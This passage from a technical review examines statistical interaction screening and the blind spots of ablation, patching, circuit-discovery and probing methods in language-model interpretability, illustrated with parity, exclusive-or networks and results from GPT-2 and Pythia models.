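The Kendall Interaction Filter of Anzarmou and colleagues avoids this by using ranks. It measures the association between two variables with Kendall's τ, which depends only on whether the variables rise and fall together. It then compares τ within each class of the outcome to τ overall. Replacing every variable with its exponential leaves the ranks unchanged and didn't affect the filter's results, whereas JCIS did poorly after the same change. The proof that the filter keeps the relevant pairs needs no assumptions about the tails of the distributions.

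The filter scores 499,500 pairs with 200 observations in about 14 seconds. JCIS took about 9 seconds per dataset of that size (920 seconds for 100 datasets), so the two are similar in speed, though they were run on different machines. The filter only handles categorical outcomes.

The filter has false positives of its own. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent normal variables and the class depends only on whether their sum is above zero. When the sum is above zero, a low X₁ requires a high X₂, and when it is below zero, a high X₁ requires a low X₂, so τ is negative within both classes but zero overall. The filter therefore gives this pair a positive score, while R is zero. Anzarmou and colleagues report that their filter beat JCIS when main effects were strong, but some of that advantage may come from the main effects themselves. The filter also scores the example with squares as zero, because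 changing the sign of X₁ reverses τ without changing Y.

*BOLT-SSI* (Zhou, Dai and colleagues, 2019) deals with additive outcomes directly. For each pair, the method fits one model with X₁ and X₂ and another that adds their product, then scores the pair by the improvement in fit. In the waiting-time example, the simpler model already fits perfectly, so the score is zero. But the method has to fit two models for every pair. Zhou and colleagues recommend this version, called SSI, for up to about 10,000 variables.

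For larger problems, a faster version called BOLT-SSI splits every variable into two or three levels and stores the levels as bit strings, so the computer can count combinations with simple logical operations. BOLT-SSI screened about 50 billion pairs of genetic variants in 5,123 people.

Splitting continuous variables loses a lot of information. In one simulation, Zhou and colleagues used 500 observations of 5,000 variables, with ten interactions between variables that had no main effects in the model. SSI kept 89% of the true interactions among its top 499 pairs, while BOLT-SSI kept 3%, rising to 62% when it could keep 5,000 pairs. Zhou and colleagues calculate that estimating a correlation from split variables needs at most 21% more data, but that figure comes from a formula for Kendall's τ on unsplit data. Splitting two independent normal variables at their medians actually requires π²/4,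 or about 2.5, times as much data. Genetic variants have only three levels, so splitting them loses little or no information.

### Fourth-order cumulants and the cost of larger groups

Parity of three variables has no third cumulant, but it does have a fourth. For variables with mean zero, the fourth joint cumulant is

κ₄(Y, X₁, X₂, X₃) = E[YX₁X₂X₃] − Cov(Y, X₁)Cov(X₂, X₃) − Cov(Y, X₂)Cov(X₁, X₃) − Cov(Y, X₃)Cov(X₁, X₂)

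With parity coded as −1 and +1, the average product is 1 and all the covariances are zero, so κ₄ is 1.

The subtracted terms remove dependence that comes only from pairs. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are independent ±1 coin flips, Y is a copy of X₁, and X₃ is a copy of X₂. The product YX₁X₂X₃ is always 1, as it would be under parity. But Cov(Y, X₁) × Cov(X₂, X₃) is also 1, so subtracting it correctly gives a cumulant of zero.

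These terms are easy to overlook because they don't exist at order three. The 2018 paper defines the joint cumulant of any number of variables as the average product of their deviations, which is correct only for two or three variables. *Marginal and Interactive Feature Screening of Ultra-high Dimensional Feature Spaces* (Reese, 2019) uses the same average in a version of the screen that handles several outcomes at once. With correlated variables, that score would flag groups that contain only pairwise dependence. The 2021 paper gives the correct general formula, which sums over all the ways of dividing the variables into groups.

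No one in this line of work screens groups larger than pairs. Reese extends the theory to groups of any size but tests only pairs because of the computation required. With p variables, the number of groups of size k grows roughly as pᵏ/k!.

| Size of group | Groups among 1,000 variables |
|---|---|
| 2 | 499,500 |
| 3 | 166 million |
| 4 | 41 billion |

The 234,754 genetic variants form about 78,000 times as many triples as pairs. Even if scoring a triple took no longer than scoring a pair, the four-hour search over pairs would become a search of about 36 years over triples.

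### Parity in passive data

A larger sample does little to reduce this computation. Suppose the output is the parity of 10 out of 1,000 independent, fair binary inputs. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of ten. Each observation rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so 100 observations would almost certainly leave only the right one. But checking every set would still take about eight million years at a billion sets per second.

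A faster search would need some way to distinguish a partly correct set from a wrong one. Parity provides none, so an algorithm can't build the set one variable at a time the way forward selection does.

This problem affects every method that relies on averages over the data, including correlations and cumulants of every order. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so for any function of the inputs with values between −1 and 1, the squares of its correlations with all possible parities add up to at most 1. At most 10,000 parities can therefore have a correlation of 0.01 or more with that function. An average over 10,000 observations has an error of about 0.01, so smaller correlations can't be distinguished from noise. Each average can then test at most 10,000 of the 2.6 × 10²³ sets, and the search needs at least 10¹⁹ averages.

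If the outputs contain no errors, Gaussian elimination can find the set from slightly more than 1,000 observations without checking every candidate, because parity is a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Elimination fails if even a few per cent of the outputs are wrong, because it adds many equations together and the errors accumulate. Known algorithms for noisy parity are faster than checking every set, but their running time still grows as p to a power proportional to k.

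All of this applies to passive data, where we observe the inputs but don't choose them. Choosing the inputs makes the problem easy, because flipping one input flips the output exactly when that input belongs to the parity. One baseline run, followed by 1,000 runs that each flip a different input from the baseline, would identify all ten inputs in the parity.

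## What does ablating one component measure?

Ablating a component is similar to flipping one input of a parity function, because it changes one part of the network and leaves the rest on. If the component acts only in combination with others, those others are still active during the ablation. A single ablation should therefore detect some interactions that a correlation screen misses, and algebra shows which ones.

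### The interactions inside a single ablation

For a given input, let v(S) be the network's output when a researcher keeps the components in the set S and ablates the rest. With two components, v({1,2}) is the output of the intact network, v({1}) is the output with component 2 ablated, and v(∅) is the output with both ablated. A network with n components has 2ⁿ such values.

The Möbius transform rewrites these values as a sum of terms, one for each group of components. The term m(T) is the part of the output that needs every component in T and that no smaller group accounts for. For one and two components,

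m({1}) = v({1}) − v(∅)

m({1,2}) = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The second formula is the pair interaction. For larger groups, m(T) is v(T) minus the terms of all the smaller groups inside T, including the empty one. So v(S) is the sum of the terms of all the groups inside S, including S itself.

The output of the intact network therefore contains every term. If a researcher ablates component i, the terms that involve i disappear and the others remain. The difference is

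v(all) − v(all but i) = sum of m(T) over every group T that contains i

The single-ablation effect includes the component's own term, all its pair interactions, all its three-way interactions, and so on. It is positive when the ablation lowers the output. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) call it the full effect and contrast it with the effect of adding a component when all the others are absent, which is m({i}).

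Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each x is 1 when its component is on and 0 when it is ablated. Ablating the first component lowers the output from 5 to 2, because the three terms that contain x₁ each fall from 1 to 0. Turning on the first component when the other two are ablated raises the output by only 1.

The two effects can have opposite signs. Fumagalli and colleagues tested a language model that rates sentiment on the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" made the rating more negative by itself and more positive in the full sentence, because there it reduced the weight of "bad" and increased that of "enjoyable".

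A marginal effect is different again. It is the average effect of keeping component i when each of the other components is on half the time. A group of t components that includes i contributes only if the other t − 1 are all on, which happens with probability 1/2^(t−1). The average effect is therefore

sum of m(T) / 2^(t−1) over every group T that contains i

*A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2016) gives this formula for the Banzhaf index, a measure from game theory. The formula has the same terms as a single ablation, but with smaller weights for larger groups, so different combinations of terms cancel.

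### AND, OR, exclusive-or and addition

The table applies these formulas to two components, each contributing 1 when it is on and 0 when it is ablated. The numbers are the same for both.

| Rule | Ablation from the intact model | Restoration from the fully ablated model | Effect averaged over masks | Pair interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | ½ | −1 |
| Exclusive-or | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
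| Addition | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under OR, the output is 1 whether both components are on or either one is ablated, so the single-ablation effect is 0. This effect is the sum of the component's own Möbius term, which is 1, and its pair interaction, which is −1. Averaging the effect over masks halves the weight of the interaction, so the average effect is ½. Under exclusive-or, the component's own term is 1 and its interaction is −2, so the single-ablation effect is −1 and the average effect is 0.

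Single ablation detects exclusive-or but misses OR, while the averaged marginal effect does the reverse. This also holds for larger groups. In a parity of any number of components, ablating one always flips the output. If any one of ten components is sufficient, the output doesn't change until all ten are ablated.

The zero for OR is also harder to remove. The marginal effect in exclusive-or is zero only when the inputs are evenly balanced. Ablating a single OR component gives zero without any averaging, so changing the input balance or adding more data doesn't help.

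The effect in the exclusive-or row is negative, so a researcher who ranks components by how much the output falls would put the inputs of exclusive-or at the bottom, below components that do nothing. To find them, the researcher has to rank by the absolute size of the effect.

Explanation methods use different columns of this table. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) classifies methods partly by whether they remove one feature from a full model, add one to an empty model, or average over many sets of features. The Shapley value, a popular average from game theory, also gives 0 for the exclusive-or of two components.

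In every row, the ablation effect minus the restoration effect equals the pair interaction. With more than two components, the difference is the sum of all the interactions that involve the component. Two sweeps of n + 1 runs each can therefore show that a component interacts with others, but not which ones. They can't detect interactions that cancel in the sum.

Whether a single ablation counts as a first-order effect depends on how the components' on and off states are coded, as main effects in a regression do. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) starts from the intact model and expands the damage in terms of the components that are off, so the effect of ablating one component is a first-order term by definition. For an OR of two components, both first-order terms are 0, and the pair term accounts for all the damage.

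Gong and colleagues also prove that the problem affects more than ablation. They construct a component that does nothing until another one fails, and an irrelevant component with the same activation, slope and single-ablation effect. No score that uses only these three measurements, including attribution patching, can distinguish the two.

### Resampling an activation

On real data, components are not simply on or off. Their activations vary from prompt to prompt, and resample ablation swaps in a value from another random prompt. Suppose the activations x₁, …, xₙ are independent and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Any function of them is a sum of products, with a coefficient c(S) for each group S:

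f(x) = sum over S of c(S) × (product of the activations in S)

Flipping xᵢ reverses the sign of every product that contains xᵢ and leaves the others unchanged. The output therefore changes by twice the sum of the terms containing xᵢ. When we square this change and average it, the cross terms vanish, because the product of two different terms averages zero. The mean squared change is then 4 times the sum of c(S)² over the groups containing i. A resampled value differs from the original only half the time, so for resampling,

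mean squared change = 2 × sum of c(S)² over every group S that contains i

The sum on the right is the total-order Sobol index of xᵢ, the part of the output's variance that involves xᵢ, alone or in combination with other variables. *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) gives the same identity for independent variables in general. The factor of 2 applies when the index is expressed as a plain variance, but the index is often divided by the output's total variance.

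The covariance of xᵢ with the output is the average of f(x) × xᵢ. Every term of f except the one in xᵢ alone contributes zero to this average, so the covariance equals the coefficient of that term. The square of this coefficient is the first-order index. The table compares the measures for f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃.

| Activation | Correlation with output | First-order index | Total-order index | Mean squared change when resampled |
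|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.45 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

A correlation screen would keep x₁ and discard the other two, although they account for four fifths of the variance. Resampling would rank them first. The reason is the order of the steps. Correlation averages the effect of x₂ over the values of x₃, which cancels it, while the mean squared change squares each effect before averaging. (For continuous activations, correlation misses even more, since it picks up only the linear part of the first-order effect.)

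Statisticians have long used this kind of resampling to measure a variable's importance in a random forest. They shuffle the variable's values among the observations and record how much the prediction error rises. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021), in *MDA for random forests*, explain that when the variables are independent, this increase also measures twice the total-order index. On real data, the total-order index can differ greatly from the first-order index. In a model of California house prices, Fumagalli and colleagues found that median income had almost no effect by itself but a strong total effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude.

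With independent activations, the total-order index is zero only if the output doesn't depend on the activation at all. The index is therefore nonzero for each input to OR when the two inputs are independent fair coin flips. Resampling one input changes the output a quarter of the time, when the other input is 0 and the new value differs from the old. In the earlier table, ablating one component of OR had no effect because both components were always on.

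### What can still hide a component

This guarantee depends on independent activations, squared effects, a sensitive measure of the output and a representative set of prompts. Real experiments often lack at least one of these.

Many researchers average the signed change in the output over prompts instead of its square. In −1/+1 coding, exclusive-or is y = ab, where a and b are independent and each equally likely to be −1 or +1. Setting a to zero lowers the output by ab, which is +1 on half the prompts and −1 on the other half. The average effect is zero, although the ablation changes the output on every prompt. A sweep of single ablations can therefore miss exclusive-or if the researcher averages before taking absolute values.

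Whether the effects cancel depends on how y is defined. Suppose the model answers yes-or-no questions correctly, both answers are equally common, and y is the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If ablation lowers y by 1 when the answer is "yes" and raises it by 1 when the answer is "no", the average effect is zero. If y is instead the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one, the same ablation lowers y by 1 on every prompt, so the average effect is −1.

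Independence is probably the least realistic assumption. Li and Janson observe that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly. Suppose three components carry identical copies of the same bit, and a later layer outputs their majority. Replacing one copy never changes the majority, so each component has a mean squared change of zero. If the three bits were independent, resampling one would change the output a quarter of the time.

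Ablating one component can also miss copies of a signal, even when the copies don't interact. If a later layer averages ten copies, resampling one changes the output by a tenth as much as resampling all of them together. The squared change is only a hundredth as large, so ten components that jointly determine the output could all fall below a cut-off of 2% of the full effect.

Dependence between variables also causes errors in the other direction. Bénard and colleagues show that it adds a term to the shuffling measure, which grows as the dependence increases, so the measure no longer ranks variables by their contribution to the variance of the output.

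A natural remedy, drawing the replacement only from values that are plausible given the other activations, can hide a component's effect. If the other activations determine each component's value, the only plausible replacement is the original value, so the measured effect is zero for every component. Fumagalli and colleagues simulated a milder case with four variables, three of which affected the outcome. When all the correlations were 0.9, removing any one variable this way had little effect. When they scored each variable by itself, the irrelevant one scored as well as the other three.

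A saturated metric can make components with additive effects look redundant. Suppose two components each add 5 to the logit difference between the right answer and a single alternative, and nothing else contributes.

| Components on | Logit difference | Probability of the right answer | Right answer ranked first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 99.995% | Yes |
| One | 5 | 99.3% | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | 50% | Tied |

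Each ablation removes half of the logit difference. The probability of the correct answer falls by 0.7 percentage points after one ablation and by 50 after both. Accuracy would not change if either component were ablated alone. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that such all-or-nothing metrics can make significant contributors look unimportant, and they trust the logit difference most when metrics give different results. The logit difference can still mislead when the model strongly favours the wrong answer on a corrupted prompt, because a patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit and look like an improvement.

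The last possibility is that the prompts never use the mechanism. In y = ab, ablating a has no effect on any prompt where b is zero. If b is nonzero on only one prompt in a thousand, a sweep over a hundred prompts will probably find no effect from ablating a. The choice of corrupted prompt matters for a similar reason, since patching can't find components that do the same thing on the clean and corrupted prompts.

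### Noising and denoising

The first two columns of the table for AND, OR, exclusive-or and addition correspond roughly to two kinds of patching. Noising runs the model on a clean prompt and inserts one activation from a corrupted prompt, to see whether this breaks the behaviour. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt and inserts one clean activation, to see whether this restores the behaviour. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising tests whether an activation is necessary for the behaviour and denoising tests whether it is sufficient.

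In one example circuit, components A and B feed into C, and only C is connected to the output. If C computes A AND B, noising either input breaks the behaviour. Denoising one input doesn't restore it, because the other is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. If C computes A OR B, denoising either input restores the behaviour, but noising one input has no effect, so noising finds only C. In transformers, an AND can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR when two heads do the same job in parallel, as with backup heads.

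Denoising differs from the restoration column when components work in sequence. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words.

Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary, but denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's clean activation already contains the head's contribution, so inserting it restores the answer even though the head is still processing random words. If a researcher instead ablated every other component and let the neuron compute normally, the neuron would receive nothing useful from the head and the answer would not return. A successful denoising experiment therefore doesn't show that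 the rest of the circuit is unnecessary.

A narrower corruption helps. If we replace only "Nobel" with a random word, the prompt still contains "Peace", and denoising the head is enough to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring a model because denoising tends to find too few components and noising too many.

Removing one component from the intact model and restoring one to the fully corrupted model can both miss components that matter. If a later layer needs at least two of three components, the output stays the same when the intact model loses one or the fully corrupted model regains one, so both tests give zero for all three. Each component's average effect over masks is ½, because it changes the outcome whenever exactly one of the other two is on, which is the case in half the masks.

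### Logic gates in GPT-2 small

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) turn the AND/OR analysis into a method for labelling the connections in a real model. They treat attention heads and MLPs as nodes in a graph and ablate the edges between them instead of the nodes. Edges that lead to the same node can form an AND gate, an OR gate or an ADDER gate, in which their contributions add up.

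Their first corollary is that noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. The search method determines how much of an OR gate noising finds.

- A greedy search, such as the ACDC algorithm, removes edges one at a time and leaves an edge out if its removal made little difference. It removes the first edge of an OR gate without any effect. Removing the second edge now breaks the gate, so the search keeps it. The order of the search determines which edge survives.
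- A linear estimate, such as edge attribution patching (EAP), scores each edge while all the others are intact. Both edges of the OR gate score about zero, and it loses the whole gate.
- A learned mask, as in the EdgePruning method, keeps one edge because the circuit needs it and drops the other because the method rewards small circuits. The random starting values can determine which one it keeps.

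Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer with two heads that each output 1. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so if x is the sum of the two outputs, ReLU(x − 1) gives an AND gate and 1 − ReLU(1 − x) gives an OR gate. With both heads on, the OR gate's slope is zero, so a method based on slopes detects neither head.

Their second corollary concerns faithful circuits, which reproduce the model's behaviour by themselves, and complete circuits, whose removal from the model destroys that behaviour. The smallest faithful circuit needs all the AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate. The smallest complete circuit needs all the OR and ADDER edges but only one edge from each AND gate. A circuit can therefore be faithful even if it omits most of the model's redundancy.

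To label edges in GPT-2 small, researchers searched for one circuit by noising and another by denoising. They labelled an edge AND if it appeared only in the noising circuit, OR if only in the denoising circuit, and ADDER if in both. Then, on a task of completing sentences about Mary and John, they removed one or two edges leading to the same node, 30 times per node.

Removing two edges from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two from an ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one. Removing one edge from an OR gate did little damage. The OR result partly follows from how edges are labeled, since an edge is labeled OR because removing it by noising had little effect. The AND result is stronger evidence, because the labels don't depend on what happens when two edges are missing.

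They also combined noising and denoising in a single search and tested it on two more tasks, comparing years and grammatical agreement. At equal edge counts between 100 and 5,000, removing the combined circuit damaged the model more than removing the noising circuit did. The difference was largest for EAP, as expected, because EAP misses whole OR gates. The combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising circuits for ACDC and EdgePruning, and more faithful for EAP. Circuits from denoising alone were less faithful.

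If the theory is right, noising should also give different circuits on different runs, because the choice between OR edges is arbitrary. Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges that differed between each pair. At 5,000 edges on the Mary-and-John task, the noising circuits differed from one another on more edges than the combined circuits did, with about 510 more for EdgePruning, 127 for ACDC and 15 for EAP. This fits the theory, but the EdgePruning figure is hard to interpret because the combined version of that method averages two separately trained masks, which would probably reduce random variation even in a model without OR gates.

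The gates on this task fit earlier findings about the heads. AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. For example, heads that continue repeated patterns needed input both from heads that detect repeated words and from heads that attend to the previous word. OR gates almost always received edges from several heads with the same function, as expected if those heads are redundant. ADDER gates contributed most to the output.

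The count of each gate type is much less informative. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, whereas EdgePruning found mostly ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues also matched the sizes of the noising and denoising circuits, to avoid mislabelling ADDER edges. When the sizes match, the number of edges found only by noising must equal the number found only by denoising, so the method forces AND and OR edges to be about equally common in any model.

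The labels also do not include exclusive-or. Chen and colleagues state that AND, OR and ADDER gates can represent any circuit, but turning on an input never lowers the output of these gates, whereas it can lower the output of an exclusive-or gate. Both noising and denoising detect the inputs of exclusive-or, so the method would label them ADDER. Removing two edges would distinguish the gates, because the second removal increases the damage from an ADDER gate but returns an exclusive-or gate to its original output. Chen and colleagues measured this effect but reported it for ADDER gates as a group, where a few exclusive-or gates would be easy to overlook.

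## What can a probe on a single neuron or feature miss?

A probe reads a property from a network's activations without changing them, so like a correlation screen, it is observational. Fitting a separate linear probe to every neuron and ranking the neurons by probe performance is a marginal screen in the statistical sense. For a yes-or-no property, a one-neuron linear probe has zero slope exactly when the neuron's average activation is the same in both classes, or equivalently, when its activation is uncorrelated with the label.

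### A two-neuron network for exclusive-or

The probe and the ablation can give different results even in a very small network. In one example, the inputs a and b are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

The neuron h₁ counts how many inputs are on, and h₂ is the same AND gate as in Chen and colleagues' toy transformer.

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Output with h₁ zeroed | Output with h₂ zeroed |
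|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

When the output is 1, h₁ is always 1. When the output is 0, h₁ is 0 or 2, which also averages 1. So h₁ has zero correlation with the output, and a linear probe on it assigns every input a probability of one half. The correlation for h₂ is −0.58. Yet zeroing either neuron breaks the function, and zeroing h₁, the less correlated neuron, does more damage, with a mean squared change of 1.5 against 1 for h₂.

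Although the inputs a and b interact, the output is a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂, so the two neurons' pair interaction under ablation is zero on every input. Cancellation hides h₁, as in Fan and Lv's simulated linear model. The two neurons have a correlation of 0.82, and when h₁ rises, h₂ on average subtracts as much from the output as h₁ adds. An iterative screen also works here, because h₁ has a correlation of 0.58 with the residuals left after fitting h₂. A linear probe on both neurons recovers the output exactly.

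A nonlinear probe on h₁ alone would succeed too, because h₁ equals 1 exactly when the output is 1, so the probe only has to check whether the activation lies between 0.5 and 1.5. No probe could succeed on a neuron that just copied a or b, since each input is independent of the output. Zeroing that neuron would still change the output on half of the inputs.

### Sparse probing

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) introduced sparse probing, in which a linear classifier may use at most k neurons of a layer. They looked for more than 100 properties, such as the language of a text or the tense of a verb, in seven Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Finding the best k neurons is a hard combinatorial problem, so the usual shortcut is to score each neuron by itself, keep the top k, and fit a logistic regression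 to those.

One common score is the difference between a neuron's average activation in the two classes. Another is mutual information, which detects any statistical dependence between the neuron and the label. On the exclusive-or network, the two scores rank the neurons in opposite orders.

| Score | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between class averages (absolute) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mutual information with the activation | 1 bit | 0.31 bits |
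| Mutual information with whether the neuron is active | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |

h₁ has the highest possible mutual information score, but when k is 1, the final step fits a logistic regression on h₁ alone, which cannot use that information.

Gurnee and colleagues also propose two methods that look at neurons together. Adaptive thresholding fits a probe to many neurons, drops those with the smallest coefficients, refits, and repeats. Optimal sparse probing searches for the best set of k neurons and can prove that the set is optimal, though only for small k. But to save computation, both methods first keep only the neurons with the largest difference between class averages, so a neuron like h₁ would probably be discarded before the joint search began. Two-stage searches in genetics lose pure interactions in the same way.

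Joint selection still helps with neurons that are individually weak or ambiguous. In an early layer of Pythia 1B, three neurons each respond to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases. The sum of their activations separates "social security" from the other word combinations almost perfectly. Each of the three has a marginal effect, so a one-at-a-time ranking can find them. A harder case is a property such as "living female soccer player", which a model might well represent through separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". Gurnee and colleagues expect a probe on one neuron to do badly on such a property and a probe on three to do well. They also warn that a search for the smallest sufficient set may leave out redundant neurons, and suggest removing the selected neurons and searching again to find them.

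### Probing groups of learned features

Researchers now often probe learned features, which they usually obtain from a second network called a sparse autoencoder. The selection step has changed little, and three recent papers all build a group of features from individual scores. *AbsTopK* (2025) picks features by the difference between class averages before fitting a probe, on 35 classification tasks. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does the same and keeps the top one or five. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps the 1, 20 or 100 features with the highest mutual information between the label and whether the feature is active.

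In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) compared this approach with joint selection in an image generator. The task was to find the features for each of 20 kinds of object, then suppress them and see whether that object disappeared from the pictures while other objects remained. Baker's method, which ranks features one at a time and uses a classifier only to decide how many to keep, scored 0.833 out of 1. Adaptive thresholding and optimal sparse probing both scored 0.830. When Baker tuned the strength of the suppression by trial and error, Baker's method scored 0.911, adaptive thresholding scored 0.845, and optimal sparse probing, the fully joint method, came last at 0.804.

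This is decent evidence that ranking features one at a time is good enough for finding the features of a visible object. It is almost no evidence about interactions, because optimal sparse probing searched only the 50 features whose averages differed most between classes, and every classifier was linear.

### Probes with product terms

A linear probe can miss information even when it reads the right neurons, because it can only add up their activations. If a network carries a and b in separate neurons and has not yet combined them, a linear probe on both neurons cannot compute their exclusive-or. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) encoded two such variables in random directions of a 64-dimensional space. A linear probe on the whole space was 50.1% accurate, which is about chance, while a quadratic probe, which also uses products of pairs of coordinates, reached 100%.

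They then tested subject-verb agreement on three Pythia models. A subject and a verb agree if both are singular or both are plural, which is exclusive-or with the answers swapped. For each of the two words, they computed the scores of 30 linear probes for simpler properties, then trained a second probe to predict agreement from all 60 scores. Performance is on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

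| Model | Linear | One product of two weighted sums | All pairwise products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 |

The linear probe beats chance, presumably because singular and plural words are not equally common, and exclusive-or has marginal effects when its inputs are unbalanced. The probe with all pairwise products overfits, scoring almost perfectly on its training data. Overfitting is worse with raw activations, because two activation vectors of Pythia 410M contain 2,048 numbers, which have about 2.1 million squares and pairwise products. Probes on the raw activations, including one with products between the two words, scored 20 to 32 points below the single-product probe.

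Lee and Kondor took the subject and the verb from different sentences, so their experiment shows what a probe can compute from the two words, but not whether the model computes agreement. The single-product probe also depends on the 30 simpler probes, each of which needs a linearly readable property that someone has already thought of.

### Is exclusive-or linearly readable in language models?

A linear probe on the whole activation vector may be able to read an exclusive-or that the network has already computed, as in the hidden layer of the two-neuron network. In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, Sam Marks tested whether linear probes can read exclusive-ors from language models even for pairs of properties that the models have no evident reason to combine. The idea came from a remark by another researcher, Rohin Shah, which Marks thought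 absurd and set out to refute.

Marks used 1,500 statements about the locations of cities, such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada", and their 1,500 negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Marks then trained linear probes on the activations of Llama 2 13B at the final full stop, a vector of 5,120 numbers. One probe was trained to detect whether a statement either began with "Alice" or contained "not", but not both. Such exclusive-or probes were perfect or nearly perfect on held-out statements in every case Marks tried.

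The relevant baseline is 75% rather than 50%, because a linear probe can easily read OR, which agrees with exclusive-or in three of the four combinations. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, probes could still read "Alice" and "not", but the exclusive-or probe no longer beat 75%. So the result depends on something the model learned, not just on passing two properties through many nonlinear layers.

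Replies to the post cast doubt on the word "arbitrary". One commenter found that Pythia 70M beat 75% only in its last layer, at one point in training. Another tried a different model, combining "Alice" with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and got no higher than 75%, but had low confidence in the result.

Why would a model represent such a useless combination? One suggestion in the replies is that it computes many combinations early on because any of them might prove useful later. Another is that the model writes the first property slightly differently when the second is present, for example because the same attention heads carry both. The pair interaction formula makes this second idea precise. Let m(1,1) be the average activation vector when both properties are present, m(1,0) when only the first is, and so on. The interaction is now a vector:

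m(1,1) − m(1,0) − m(0,1) + m(0,0)

If this vector is not a mixture of the shifts that the two properties cause separately, some direction separates the exclusive-or classes on average. If there is little noise along that direction, a linear probe can read exclusive-or almost perfectly, even if the vector is very short. Marks's data are consistent with this explanation. "Not" and "Alice" appeared in the first and third principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth component onward.

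A full-vector probe can detect a combination that single-neuron probes miss, because its weights may be spread thinly over thousands of neurons. But it gives little information about which neurons matter.

It also creates a problem for probes meant to read a simple property. Suppose a researcher trains a probe for *a* on data where *b* is always 0. The exclusive-or of *a* and *b* equals *a* on those data, but is its opposite when *b* is 1. Marks calculated that if a model represented everything equally strongly, the probe's accuracy would fall to 50% on data where *b* is 1. In practice, a probe for true statements trained on the "Alice" examples worked well on the "Bob" examples, and only transfer to negated statements was noticeably worse. *Compressed Computation* (2025) offers an explanation from a toy model, where both *a* and the exclusive-or are linearly readable but the exclusive-or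 needs larger weights. The published weights give a sum of squares 5.8 times as large for the exclusive-or, so a probe with the usual penalty on large weights will favour *a*.

### Information that the network does not use

A probe can also make the opposite error and select a neuron that has no effect on the output. For example, we could add a third neuron, h₃ = ReLU(a − b), to the exclusive-or network with an outgoing weight of zero. It is active only when a is 1 and b is 0, so its correlation with the output is 0.58, as strong as that of h₂. A probe would rank h₃ above h₁, even though ablating h₃ doesn't change the output.

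Large models show the same gap between what a probe can read and what affects the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model picked the wrong one of about 50 candidate answers, a linear probe on the final layer identified the right one 73.9% of the time. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that probes on Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba, could often read which broader category a word belonged to, but the directions they used only weakly controlled the model's predictions.

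*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two standard checks on probes. A control task gives each word a random label to measure how well a probe can do by memorising words. Unlike the control task, the second check, from Elazar and colleagues, tests whether the model uses the information. It removes the direction that the probe found and measures how much the model's performance suffers.

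If ablating a neuron that a probe has picked out has little effect, the neuron's role remains ambiguous. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that indicated a person's gender, occupation or whether they were alive, but ablating them one at a time barely affected the model's answers about those facts. The neurons may have been responding to a fact the model had worked out earlier, without contributing to its answers. Or they may have contributed, but ablating one had little effect because other neurons carried the same fact. Ablating a neuron for French text did matter, but less in larger models. It raised the loss on French by 8% in the smallest Pythia model and by 0.2% in the largest.

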